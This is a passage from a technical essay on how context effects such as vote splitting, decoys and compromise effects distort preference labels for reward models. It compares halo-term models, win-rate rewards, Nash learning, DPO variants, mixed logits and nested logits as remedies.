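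The largest hotel dataset, from the booking site Expedia, has about 276,000 bookings and up to 38 hotels per search. On this data, *DeepHalo* reports a held-out loss of 2.624 for the logit and 2.526 for its own model. An ordinary neural network that scores each hotel separately reached 2.576, so about half of the improvement doesn't come from context effects. The comparison doesn't include a neural network limited to pairwise terms, so we can't tell how much of the other half pairwise terms would achieve.

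Tomlinson and Benson did test a simpler model, the linear context logit, on Expedia data and compared it with a mixed logit that had five types of customer. On the whole dataset, the context terms raised the log-likelihood by 1,856, while the mixture raised it by only 450. But the mixture ranked hotels in held-out searches much better. On a scale from 0 (the booked hotel ranked first) to 1 (the booked hotel ranked last), the average was 0.386 for the logit, 0.380 for the linear context logit and 0.320 for the mixture. Likelihood is the more relevant measure for a reward model, because policy training depends on the size of the reward gaps as well as their order.

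The odd-one-out photographs are the clearest evidence for pairwise terms, but the task almost guarantees this because the right answer depends on which other photographs are shown. Seshadri and colleagues found that the full CDM had a held-out loss of 0.843, compared with 1.099 for random guessing. It beat both the logit and mixed logits, despite having more parameters than there were choices. Versions that replaced the table of parameters with short vectors did much better still.

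### Many copies of one response

The dog and cat example showed that when there are many near-duplicates, adding up halo terms corrects too much and averaging them corrects too little. A second example, using calculated rather than experimental figures, shows why this happens and how quickly each error grows.

Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer responses of type A and the rest prefer type B. A screen shows $k$ interchangeable A responses and one B. The annotators who prefer A divide evenly among the A responses, so each gets $1/k$ of the votes that a single one would get, and its utility has to fall by $\ln k$. The second A response lowers the utility of each by 0.69, the third by a further 0.41 and the tenth by only 0.11.

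A halo model subtracts the same amount, $c$, for every additional copy, so the total is $c(k-1)$. If the developer has labels only from screens with one or two A responses, the best fit is $c=\ln 2$. The predicted odds that an annotator picks any of the A responses over B are then

$$\frac{7}{3}\times k\times 2^{-(k-1)}.$$

The table compares these predictions with those of two other models. The logit uses the reward gap from screens with one response of each type. The linear context logit averages over the choice set instead of summing, and its only feature is whether a response is type A. Like the halo model, it fits the screens with one and two A responses exactly.

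| A responses shown | True share of type A | Logit | Halo terms added up | Linear context logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 82% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 70% | 88% | 64% | 71% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 54% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 92% | 42% | 74% |
| 10 | 70% | 96% | 4% | 81% |

With three A responses, the halo terms reduce the error from about 18 percentage points to 6. With four they barely help, and with five they increase the error, because the model predicts that most people will choose B. Seshadri and colleagues defend the additive assumption as a decent approximation for small choice sets, and in this example it works up to about three copies of A.

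With averaging, the error grows more slowly. The A responses' share of the screen is one half when there is one, two thirds with two and three quarters with three, but it can never exceed 1, so the penalty in the linear context logit levels off at $\ln 8$ while the correct penalty keeps growing. In models that average over only the other responses, the penalty levels off at a lower value, $\ln 4$, and these models predict 87 percent for ten copies.

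The developer can avoid most of the error by collecting labels on screens of every size the model will need to predict. If the labels come equally from screens with one to four A responses, the best value of $c$ falls to about 0.46. The predictions on those screens are then between 68 and 73 percent, but the same model predicts 26 percent for ten copies. So additive terms can fit a narrow range of screens well and fail outside it.

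Complete vote splitting is also an extreme case. Bakshi and colleagues found an average shift of only 0.10 in log-odds for answers from related language models. Suppose the second copy lowers each A response's utility by 0.10 and the total penalty again grows with the logarithm of $k$. With four A responses on the screen, their true combined share would be 88.4 percent. Additive terms would predict 87.4 percent and the logit 90.3 percent. When splitting is this weak, adding and averaging differ little on ordinary screens, but the logit's error is also small.

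### Which context effects fit

A pairwise model exactly fits vote splitting between two similar responses, with a negative halo term in each direction. It also exactly fits the attraction effect of a single decoy, with a positive term from the decoy to the response that dominates it. The fit is less certain with two decoys, because the model adds their effects. Simonson's estimate of 1.17 for dominating another option would become 2.34, which would multiply the odds by about 10 instead of 3. The experiments by Simonson and by Huber and colleagues used one decoy at a time, so they do not show whether the effects add up.

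A model that calculates halo terms from features must distinguish a flawed copy from an equally good one. In the linear context logit, one number describes how the average level of a feature changes that feature's own weight. Tomlinson and Benson note that a negative value is consistent with the similarity effect and a positive value with the attraction effect. The same number therefore cannot represent both effects. Separate target and context vectors are more flexible because they allow a flawed copy to affect a good response differently from how the good response affects the copy.

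There is less agreement about the compromise effect. *DeepHalo* classifies it as a joint effect of the two extreme options, but Seshadri and colleagues list it among the effects that the CDM can accommodate. Both can be right, because a pairwise model can fit any choices among three options, whatever caused them.

Suppose a short, a medium and a long response tie in every pair, but the medium one gets half the choices when all three are shown and the others get a quarter each. One explanation is that the short and long responses jointly raise the medium one's utility by $\ln 2$. A pairwise model can instead make the short and long responses each lower the other's utility by $\ln 2$:

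| Choice set | Utilities in the pairwise model | Predicted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Short, medium | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Medium, long | 0, 0 | 50%, 50% |
| Short, long | −0.69, −0.69 | 50%, 50% |
| Short, medium, long | −0.69, 0, −0.69 | 25%, 50%, 25% |

The two explanations fit these four choice sets equally well, but adding a fourth response, D, can distinguish them. Suppose D ties with each of the others in pairs, and every screen with D and two others splits evenly three ways. The pairwise model must then predict an even split when the short, medium and long responses are shown together.

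This follows from the constraints on the halo terms. The short response and D tie when only those two are shown, and they still tie when the long response is added, so the long response has the same effect on the utility of each. By the same argument, it has the same effect on the medium response as on D. It therefore affects the short and medium responses equally and cannot break the tie between them. If the medium response still gets half the choices, the developer needs a term for the joint effect of the short and long responses.

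But people might not behave this way. Landry and Webb's formula produces a compromise effect by adding up comparisons between pairs of options. If annotators compare responses in pairs, pairwise terms describe the real cause of the effect and will also predict choices from larger sets.

### Do joint effects matter?

Some evidence suggests that choice models do not need effects above second order. *DeepHalo* fitted the shopping trips with a network limited to second-order effects and with one that allowed effects of every order. The training losses were almost identical, at 1.5339 and 1.5331 respectively. Over all 3,157 trips, the difference adds up to about 2.5 in log-likelihood. Adding five useless parameters would typically improve the fit by that much by fitting noise.

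But this comparison suggests only that effects involving three or more other options add little. It does not show that pairwise terms are enough, because what *DeepHalo* calls second-order effects already depend on two other options at once. The pairwise model had a training loss of 1.568 on most of the same data, so allowing joint effects of two options may have reduced the loss by about 0.03.

An ordinary neural network also predicted held-out choices slightly better than the pairwise model on all three datasets in the first table, with losses of 1.552 for shopping trips, 0.812 for trips to work and 0.752 for hotels. The network must have used the choice set on these data, although *DeepHalo* describes it as ignoring context effects. The models received no features of the options, so a network that ignored the choice set could learn only one utility per option, like the logit. The network's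 advantage over the pairwise model is therefore further evidence that effects beyond pairwise ones may help.

The evidence is weak because other pairwise models did better. The full CDM of Seshadri and colleagues had a held-out loss of 1.540 on shopping trips, and their versions with short vectors had lower losses. On trips to work, the full CDM's 0.808 almost matches DeepHalo's 0.807. The two papers used different test samples, so differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. To test whether joint effects matter, someone would need to fit both kinds of model equally carefully and compare them on the same test data.

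Joint effects may also be impossible to detect in ordinary datasets. Tomlinson and Benson note that the number of possible higher-order effects grows exponentially with the size of the choice set, while most datasets contain only some of the possible sets. They expect most of these effects to be zero. Ko and Li found that networks with more layers did not work well on a year of grocery purchases. Their model, which uses only pairwise terms calculated from short vectors, outperformed the existing models they tested.

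### How many labels the terms need

Halo terms can make predictions worse even when context effects are real. With $n$ labels, estimating one extra parameter raises the expected loss on new choices by about $1/(2n)$, which is the approximation behind the AIC. A halo term is worth adding only if the effect it captures reduces the loss by more than that.

For example, Tomlinson and Benson fitted the linear context logit to 5,000 choices from sets of ten sushi. The context terms improved the log-likelihood on the full dataset by 48 ($p=1.6\times10^{-7}$), but they added 36 parameters, and fitting noise would account for about 18 of the 48. The remaining 30 amount to 0.006 per choice. For the prediction test, the model was trained on 3,000 choices, so the expected loss in log-likelihood from estimating the extra parameters was $36/(2\times3{,}000)$, also 0.006 per choice. The approximation therefore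 predicts no net gain, and on held-out choices the context model ranked the chosen sushi slightly worse than the logit did, with an average of 0.274 compared with 0.273.

The same calculation applies to preference labels. In the earlier example, a flawed copy of A changed the odds of A against B from 1.5 to 2.2. Adding the right halo term would reduce the average loss by about 0.004 per label. If the developer estimates only that term, predictions start to improve after about 120 labels. If the developer estimates all eight extra parameters for four responses, and the average gain is the same, predictions would start to improve after about 970 labels. Few developers have that many labels for a single prompt, so they have to share halo terms across prompts by calculating them from features.

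A full table of halo terms can require a lot of data. Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues simulated choices from a Halo MNL and fitted both that model and the logit to them. Although the halo model was the true one, the logit had the better BIC with about 5,000 or 10,000 choices, and the halo model had the better BIC with about 50,000.

Another simulation generated choices from three types of customer, each following a logit. The logit had the better BIC with about 5,000 choices and the halo model had the better BIC with about 25,000, although no customer's utilities depended on the other options. Halo terms can approximate a mixture of tastes, so a halo model's better predictions on a large dataset do not prove that the other options changed anyone's utilities.

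Short vectors require less data than a full table of halo terms. Going from 10 to 100 options multiplies Ko and Li's lower bound on the number of labels by 100 for the table, but by only 10 for vectors of a fixed length. A network that calculates the vectors from the text can learn from all the screens together, but it will predict well only if similar responses affect each other in similar ways across prompts.

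## Getting a usable reward out of a model that depends on the choice set

Policy training needs one score for each response. A halo model assigns the same response a different score in each choice set, and a chatbot that gives a user a single answer has no choice set. A developer who has fitted halo terms must therefore reduce these scores to one reward per response. The obvious method, keeping the base values and discarding the halo terms, can bring back the error that the terms were meant to correct.

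### Why the base value is not a safe reward

In the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, three GPT-4 responses shown with one GPT-3.5 response split the votes of the 70 percent who prefer GPT-4's writing. The log-odds of choosing a given GPT-4 response over the GPT-3.5 one are 0.85 when only those two are shown, but $\ln(7/9)=-0.25$ when all four are. A pairwise model fits both cases if each GPT-4 response has a base value 0.85 higher than the GPT-3.5 response and lowers the value of each other GPT-4 response shown by 0.55.

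The base values in the Halo MNL of Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues apply when every option is on offer. If these four responses are the full list, the base value of a GPT-4 response relative to GPT-3.5's is $0.85-2\times0.55=-0.25$. Defining base values this way leaves the predicted choices for every possible screen unchanged, but a developer who trained a policy on them would push it towards the style that most people like less.

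A third convention requires the halo terms that each response adds to the others to sum to zero, which makes the gap larger than it is in pairs. The last column below shows how much training a policy with $\beta=0.1$ would change the original odds of a GPT-4 response against the GPT-3.5 one.

| Convention | GPT-4 base value minus GPT-3.5 base value | Change in the policy's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from different models have no effect on each other | +0.85 | multiplied by 4,800 |
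| Each response's effects on the others sum to zero | +1.21 | multiplied by 186,000 |
| Base value applies when all four are shown (Halo MNL) | −0.25 | divided by 12 |

The reward $r_i$ in the recipe for a language-model reward model is also a base value, and a penalty on squared interactions pushes it towards the second row. More labels would not help to choose between the three rows, because the predicted choice probabilities are the same under every convention. The developer needs to calculate the reward from those probabilities instead.

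### Averaging over choice sets

One such reward is the average log-odds that annotators would pick a response over everything else on the screen:

$$R(i)=\operatorname{average}_{T}\;\log\frac{P(i\mid T\cup\{i\})}{1-P(i\mid T\cup\{i\})}.$$

Here $T$ is a set of other responses to the same prompt, drawn from a distribution the developer fixes in advance. If IIA holds, $R(i)$ equals the ordinary reward minus a constant, so averaging does no harm when the halo terms are zero.

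The amount of compute required depends on the model. If the model uses target and context vectors, the developer can run the language model once on each reference response and store the results. Scoring a new response then takes one run and some dot products, however many sets the average covers. A model that reads all the responses together requires a separate run for each set.

The choice of reference sets matters a lot. The next table uses the same population and assumes that people choose at random if nothing on the screen is in the style they like.

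| Other responses in each reference set | Average reward of GPT-4's style minus GPT-3.5's |
|---|---|
| Three from GPT-4 | −0.25 |
| Three, each with a 75 percent chance of coming from GPT-4 | +0.38 |
| One, from either model | +0.85 |

In the first row, a fourth GPT-4 response would get 25 percent of the choices, but a GPT-3.5 response would get 30 percent. The reward measures how much a response adds to a set that already has three GPT-4 responses. That could be the right measure for a product that offers users several drafts, but for a chatbot that gives one answer, it reintroduces vote splitting. Reference sets with only one other response avoid the problem.

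### Win rate against a reference policy

With one other response per set, the reward becomes a form of win rate. If $\rho$ is the policy that supplies the opponent, the reward is

$$R(y)=\operatorname{average}_{y'\sim\rho}\;h\big(P(y\succ y')\big),$$

where $h$ is any increasing function. The identity function gives the ordinary win rate, and the log-odds function gives the average from the last row of the table. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that all preference learning should aim at this quantity. They require an evaluation to rise with the probability that people prefer a response, and to weight each response by how often the model writes it. They prove that only win rates of this form meet both requirements.

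A win rate does not depend on the Bradley-Terry model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that it requires only the preference probabilities for the pairs of responses that the two policies can produce. Labels on pairs determine these probabilities, so a developer who has only such labels can use a general preference model instead. A halo model becomes useful when some labels come from screens that show more than two responses. If the number of responses varies across screens, the model can correct those labels for vote splitting and use them to estimate which response people would prefer in a pair.

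The function $h$ affects how strongly the reward changes the policy. In the GPT example, the average win rate is 0.2 higher for a GPT-4 response than for a GPT-3.5 response. With $\beta=0.1$, this difference multiplies the policy's odds of producing the GPT-4 response over the GPT-3.5 one by $e^2$, or about 7, whereas the log-odds version multiplies them by 4,800. A developer who switches between the two versions has to choose $\beta$ again.

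The best policy can also depend on the opponent. Consider again the five people who rank three colours, of whom three rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. Blue beats red 60 to 40 and green 60 to 40, while red beats green every time. If the reference policy answers "green" with probability $g$, blue's win rate minus red's is

$$0.1-0.5g.$$

Red therefore has the higher reward whenever the reference policy answers "green" more than 20 percent of the time. This is again a Borda count, but with the reference policy in place of the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under Bradley-Terry, every reference policy and every $h$ lead to the same unpenalised optimum, so the choice of either matters only when Bradley-Terry fails. One advantage over ordinary reward learning is that the developer can choose the reference policy and keep it fixed while the dataset grows.

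Training on a win rate takes more computation than training on a fixed score. Zhang and Ranganath sampled a fresh response from the original model at each step to serve as the opponent, which also adds noise. Their results suggest that the choice of objective may matter less than expected. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, using a separate judge model as the source of true preferences. They varied $h$, $\beta$ and the source of the preference probabilities, which was a Bradley-Terry reward model, a model that compared two responses, or the judge itself. No choice of $h$ or source was consistently best. On one dataset, models trained with ordinary RLHF won 55 to 70 percent of comparisons against the original model, while models trained on the same objective with the judge's exact preferences won only 42 to 55 percent. How far training had reduced the loss predicted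 the final win rate much better than the choice of objective did. A developer could therefore correct the reward for context effects and see no improvement because the policy training went badly.

### Policies without a reward

A developer can also drop the single score. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, each of which tries to write responses that people prefer to the other's. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the target as

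$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a random person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The resulting policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty, it is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the lottery divides its probability among the responses in the cycle.

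Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes in the population than a policy trained on a reward model. Three groups, each close to a third of the population, have preferences that together form a cycle over three responses. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, the reward model ranks the first response highest and an unpenalised policy always produces it. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy always produces the second. With group sizes of about 31, 34 and 34 percent, the Nash policy produces the three responses 34, 34 and 31 percent of the time, and these percentages change smoothly with the group sizes.

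In their maximal-lottery experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. They simulated 2,048 pairwise labels for each population. They trained one policy with standard RLHF. For the other, they sampled several answers at a time and set each answer's reward to its average win rate against the rest. This form of self-play approximates the maximal lottery.

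| Simulated preferences | RLHF policy | Maximal-lottery policy |
|---|---|---|
| Three people prefer blue to red, two prefer red to blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same five people, with green added | Red | Blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | One colour almost always | Each colour about a third of the time |

The switch from blue to red violates IIA in Arrow's sense, because no voter changed their order of blue and red. It is not evidence about Luce's condition, because every label was a choice between two colours, and the simulated voters' choices between blue and red did not depend on whether green was available. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that Xu and colleagues use "IIA" for a different property. The experiment therefore shows that a maximal lottery can correct the way RLHF combines preferences, but not that it can correct labels distorted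 by other responses on the screen. The self-play policy also received the exact percentages from the simulated dataset, so the experiment did not test the effect of errors in a learned preference model.

With a halo model, the Nash approach needs only the predicted pairwise probabilities. In the GPT example, an unpenalised Nash policy writes only in GPT-4's style, however many GPT-4 responses appeared on the labelling screens. But Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of a response can change a maximal lottery, no matter how close the copy is, although adding an exact copy leaves it essentially unchanged.

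Nash learning also has some theoretical support when people's tastes differ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained policy. When people's choices are nearly deterministic, RLHF and DPO have a ratio at least about twice as large as Nash learning's, and their ratio can be unbounded when the policy must also stay close to the original model. They assume that each person's choices follow that person's own Bradley-Terry model, so the analysis covers mixed populations but not context effects within a person.

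Users sometimes choose among several responses. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, show that Nash learning can waste the extra responses, because the policy may collapse to the answer that a narrow majority prefers. If 70 percent of users prefer GPT-4's style, three samples from the Nash policy are all in that style, and the other 30 percent would still choose a rival answer from GPT-3.5. Cai and Zheng define a game with more players, in which each policy's goal is to produce the response that a user picks from the whole set. A policy trained this way for $k$ responses can satisfy users at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any single rival response, and no method can guarantee more. With four players and ties broken at random, the equilibrium policy in the GPT example produces about 88 percent of its answers in GPT-4's style and 12 percent in GPT-3.5's. Three samples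 from it beat any single rival 75 percent of the time.

A halo model could supply the choice probabilities for such a game and represent effects that Cai and Zheng's mixtures of logits and rankings cannot, although their guarantee might no longer hold. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) also compare one response with a group, but they learn rewards with the Plackett-Luce model, so their version again assumes IIA. Cai and Zheng add that when each player's score is only its average win rate against the others, as in one form of this game, the ordinary two-player Nash policy is already an equilibrium.

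### Halo terms in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward from which a developer could remove the halo terms after fitting. They have to enter the loss itself. If $H_i(S)$ is the sum of the halo terms that act on response $i$ in the choice set $S$, the formula becomes

$$P(i\mid S)=\frac{\big(\pi(i)/\rho(i)\big)^{\beta}\,e^{H_i(S)}}{\sum_{k\in S}\big(\pi(k)/\rho(k)\big)^{\beta}\,e^{H_k(S)}}.$$

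A small extra network computes the halo terms during training, and the developer discards it afterwards. The policy's log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi(i)/\rho(i))$ replaces the base value, so the ambiguity returns in a more dangerous form. In the GPT example, a policy that favours GPT-4's responses and one that favours GPT-3.5's can have the same loss if the halo terms offset the difference between them.

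Requiring halo terms to be symmetric removes this ambiguity. If any two responses must change each other's utility by the same amount, their terms cancel when only those two are shown. The gap between their log-ratios then equals the log-odds in a pair, which is 0.85 in the example. In the vector version, the developer can give each response one vector $a_i$ and set

$$h_{ij}=-a_i\cdot a_j,$$

so that similar responses lower each other's utility and unrelated ones have no effect. The price is that the model can no longer represent cycles, because all its predictions for pairs obey Bradley-Terry. The symmetry also suits vote splitting better than decoys, since a flawed copy need not affect the original in the same way as the original affects the copy.

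The loss is a poor guide to when training should stop. Zhang and Ranganath show that even in ordinary DPO, the loss can fall while the policy's win rate also falls. With halo terms, the extra network can reduce the loss without changing the policy. Comparing saved versions of the policy by their win rates is safer.

Tang and Feng offer a general way to replace the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with other choice models, but general halo terms do not fit their framework because the prompt and the choice set can affect the probabilities in it only through the rewards of the responses shown. Suppose "dog", "cat" and "feline" all have a reward of 0. A rule that uses only these rewards gives the same probabilities for this set as for three unrelated words with the same rewards, so it has no basis for giving "dog" half the choices. The framework does allow halo terms that depend only on rewards,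 such as a bonus for appearing beside a much worse response. A term for similarity needs information about the responses themselves, as in the formula above.

### Which choices should count

All these methods give some labels more weight than others. A win rate, for example, measures what people would choose between two responses and does not include how a third would change their choice. Leaving out that change makes sense if the third response misled them, but not if it taught them something.

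Comparing options sometimes seems to help people judge them. In a 1996 experiment by Christopher Hsee, people shown only one of two second-hand music dictionaries offered more for the like-new one with 10,000 entries than for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People shown both offered more for the larger one, probably because an entry count means little without another to compare it with. An AI response about a medicine may likewise look complete until annotators see another that mentions a dangerous drug interaction the first left out. Annotators who then reject the first response have better reasons than those who never saw the warning. If the developer treats this change in preference as a halo term and discards it, the reward will favour the incomplete response.

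Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to judge what is good for them. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious rule, under which option $x$ counts as better than $y$ for a person only if that person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, in any situation that counts. Situations can differ in the options offered, the order in which they appear, and other conditions. An economist may exclude a situation given evidence that the person misunderstood the options. On this view, a developer could exclude screens on which annotators missed the dangerous interaction and keep those on which another response revealed it.

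Preference labels are noisy, so a developer would need a looser version of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, such as requiring the odds to favour A over B on every screen that counts. In the earlier power calculation, A beat B by 60 to 40 when only those two were shown and by 66 to 30 when a flawed copy of A was added. This rule would rank A above B, but policy training also needs the size of the gap, which the rule does not determine. With $\beta=0.1$, the first result multiplies the policy's odds of A over B by 58 and the second by about 2,700.

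Applying the rule to pooled labels can also show a conflict that no individual annotator has. The GPT-4 response beats the GPT-3.5 one in a pair but loses to it on the screen with four, so the looser rule would leave them unranked. Yet no annotator changed their mind, since anyone who likes GPT-4's style chooses a GPT-4 response on both screens. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is about one person's choices. To apply it properly, a developer needs labels from the same people on several screens, with enough time between screens to limit repeated answers.

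Other economists think the rule relies too heavily on choices alone. If annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one on every screen, the rule counts the wrong answer as better unless someone has separate evidence of the mistake. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, model the mental process that distorts people's preferences and use that model to infer the underlying preferences from their choices. Treating the base value as the true preference and halo terms as distortions is a simple version of this approach. But the GPT example showed that choices alone do not determine the base value, so the developer needs other evidence to justify the model of distortion.

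Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, doubt that there is always a true preference to recover. They criticise economists for assuming that inside each person is a perfectly rational chooser, and that psychological errors merely hide what that chooser wants. Evidence that people often construct preferences when asked supports this doubt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also list as an open question whether showing people pairs of sentences is a realistic way to learn what they prefer.

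Testing why an added response changed annotators' preferences can help a developer decide whether the reward should reflect that change. Suppose adding response C lowers the odds that annotators prefer A to B, apparently because C exposes a flaw in A. The developer can show new annotators only A and B, with a note describing the flaw. If the odds fall as much as they did with C present, the original annotators were probably responding to that information, and the labels collected with the note are the better ones to train on. If the note changes nothing, something else about C's presence caused the shift, and there is less reason to let it affect a chatbot that shows users one answer at a time.

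## Other ways to correct the problem, compared

Halo terms correct labels that annotators have already given. A developer can also change the labelling task so that the other responses matter less, or replace the logit with a model built for one cause of the problem. Several of these remedies handle near-duplicates better than halo terms do, but few can handle decoys.

### Changing what annotators see

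The simplest remedy is to show two responses at a time, so that no third response can split votes, act as a decoy or make one of the others look like a compromise. This requires more reading, since comparing every pair among nine responses takes 36 screens and ranking them takes one. Showing pairs may lose only a modest amount of information. Tang and Feng trained one policy on the better of two responses and another on the best of three, using labels from a reward model that scored each response alone. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.7 percent with pairs and 50.5 percent with triples, a difference of about one standard error.

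Showing annotators only two responses at a time does not solve the problem of disagreement between them. If 60 percent of choices favour A over B, every annotator may have a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A, or half may have a gap of 10 in favour of A and the other half a gap of 1.39 in favour of B, which makes the average gap 4.3 in favour of A. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with only two responses, no method can recover the average reward of a mixed population, even from unlimited labels. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) describes a further failure, in which a Bradley-Terry fit puts B above A although every annotator ranks A above B. This can happen when rewards are a weighted sum of features, but not when each response has its own free reward, because A then has the higher average win rate.

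A developer who wants to show annotators more responses at once can filter out near-duplicates before labelling. The filter converts each response to an embedding, a vector that represents its content, and drops any response too close to one already selected. This would also remove many decoys, since a flawed copy usually resembles its original. But it would miss the problem in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where three GPT-4 responses split votes because the same annotators liked their style. Those responses may have differed in wording.

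If the developer knows which responses appeal to the same people, showing equal numbers of each kind works as well as removing some of them. Suppose a screen shows two short answers and two long ones, and 60 percent of annotators prefer short answers. Each short answer gets 30 percent of the choices and each long one gets 20 percent, so the fitted reward gap between short and long answers is $\ln 1.5$, the same as if annotators had compared one short answer with one long one.

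### Modelling groups of annotators

A mixed logit assumes that each annotator belongs to a type, and that each type has its own rewards. If $\pi_t$ is the share of annotators of type $t$, and $r_i^t$ is the reward that they give response $i$, then

$$P(i\mid S)=\sum_t \pi_t\,\frac{e^{r_i^t}}{\sum_{k\in S}e^{r_k^t}}.$$

In the pet example, one type chooses only "dog" and the other chooses evenly among the cat words. The formula gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 on the three-message screen, and an even split when only "dog" and "cat" are shown. These shares are exact only with infinite reward gaps, but large enough finite gaps give shares arbitrarily close to them. The formula also predicts 50 percent for "dog" however many cat words appear, whereas halo terms fitted to two cat words predict 94 percent with eight.

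Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that mixtures of logits can approximate any model with fixed utilities and random noise, as Tang (2020) notes in *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits*. Like all such models, these mixtures cannot fit an attraction effect in which adding another response raises a response's share.

A mixture can fit some compromise effects, though perhaps for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, a short, a medium and a long response tied when shown in pairs, but the medium one got half the choices when all three appeared. A mixture reproduces this if half the people like only the medium response and the other half like both extremes equally. No mixture could have matched a 60 percent share for the medium response.

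The data requirements depend on the number of responses per prompt. A mixture of two logits over $n$ responses has $2n-1$ free parameters: $n-1$ rewards for each of the two types, plus the share of the first type. The table compares this number with the number of independent log-odds that pairs and triples provide.

| Responses | Parameters | Log-odds from all pairs | Log-odds from all triples |
|---|---|---|---|
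| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 |

Even a mixture of two logits needs choice sets of two sizes, because with three responses neither pairs nor triples alone determine the rewards. Flavio Chierichetti and colleagues proved in 2018 that pairs and triples together always determine the rewards when the two groups are equal in size. Tang extended this result to unequal groups, with rare exceptions.

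With more responses, comparisons of a single size can be enough to identify a mixture. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairs alone identify almost every mixture of two Bradley-Terry models over five or more responses, and that triples alone do so for four or more. Five and four are the smallest numbers of responses at which the log-odds outnumber the parameters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states, however, that nobody can identify annotator types from pairs and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Both can be true if the second claim covers any distribution of types, not just mixtures of two.

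The qualifier "almost every" excludes some of the cases that matter here. In the population that prefers short or long answers, every pair with one answer of each kind splits 60:40 in favor of the short one, and every other pair splits evenly. These results could come from two groups, one that always chooses short answers and one that always chooses long ones, or from a single group whose members each choose the short answer 60 percent of the time. A screen with one short answer and two long ones distinguishes these cases, because the short answer gets 60 percent of the choices if there are two groups and 43 percent if there is one.

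Repeated labels from the same annotators can do this too, even if every screen shows only two answers. Suppose each person compares a short answer with a long one twice. Members of the stubborn groups always choose the same kind of answer both times, while members of the single group do so 52 percent of the time. A developer who stores annotator identifiers can therefore fit types with fewer assumptions than one who keeps only the pooled labels.

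Developers usually fit such mixtures with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, refits each type's rewards with those probabilities as weights, and repeats. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO that use EM to train a separate policy for each type. A developer who wants one policy still has to decide how to combine the types, for example by win rates or a maximal lottery.

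Chawla and colleagues found that their mixture of Bradley-Terry models predicted language models' held-out choices better than a single Bradley-Terry model did. But a single ordering was enough for several combinations of language model and task.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* replaces separate types with a continuous range of tastes. In its probit model, each person's utilities come from a multivariate normal distribution, so someone who likes "cat" more than average can also like "feline" more than average. If the three words have equal means and variances, and $\rho$ is the correlation between "cat" and "feline", the share of "dog" is

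$$\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

This equals 1/3 when the words are unrelated, 45 percent when $\rho=0.9$, and 1/2 when the two cat words are perfect substitutes.

The researchers tested whether the correlations help predict an individual's choices. They gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict which of two other items the person would prefer. A logit cannot use the ranking, because it assigns everyone the same rewards. In one simulation, the logit was right 50 percent of the time, and a probit fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79 percent of the time. On real data, the probit's gain over the logit was small, from 66 to 68 percent for one set of sushi and about zero for films. A probit fitted to pairs usually did worse than the logit because it learned correlations that did not exist.

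Correlations mattered more for choosing which items to offer together. The best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna under the logit, but sea urchin and ordinary tuna under the best-of-three probit. The second menu is likely to please more people, since people who like sea urchin more tend to like tuna less.

### Discounting similar responses

The nested logit needs no annotator types. The developer instead sorts the responses into groups, called nests, whose members share part of their noise. If $N$ is the nest that contains response $i$, its probability is proportional to

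$$e^{r_i/\lambda}\Big(\sum_{k\in N}e^{r_k/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda-1},$$

where the sum covers the members of $N$ on the screen and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\lambda=1$, this is the ordinary logit. With $k$ equally good cat words in one nest and "dog" alone in another, the share of "dog" is $1/(1+k^\lambda)$, which approaches one half as $\lambda$ approaches zero. Each cat word's utility falls by $(1-\lambda)\ln k$, so the discount grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, as it should, and does not overcorrect as halo terms do.

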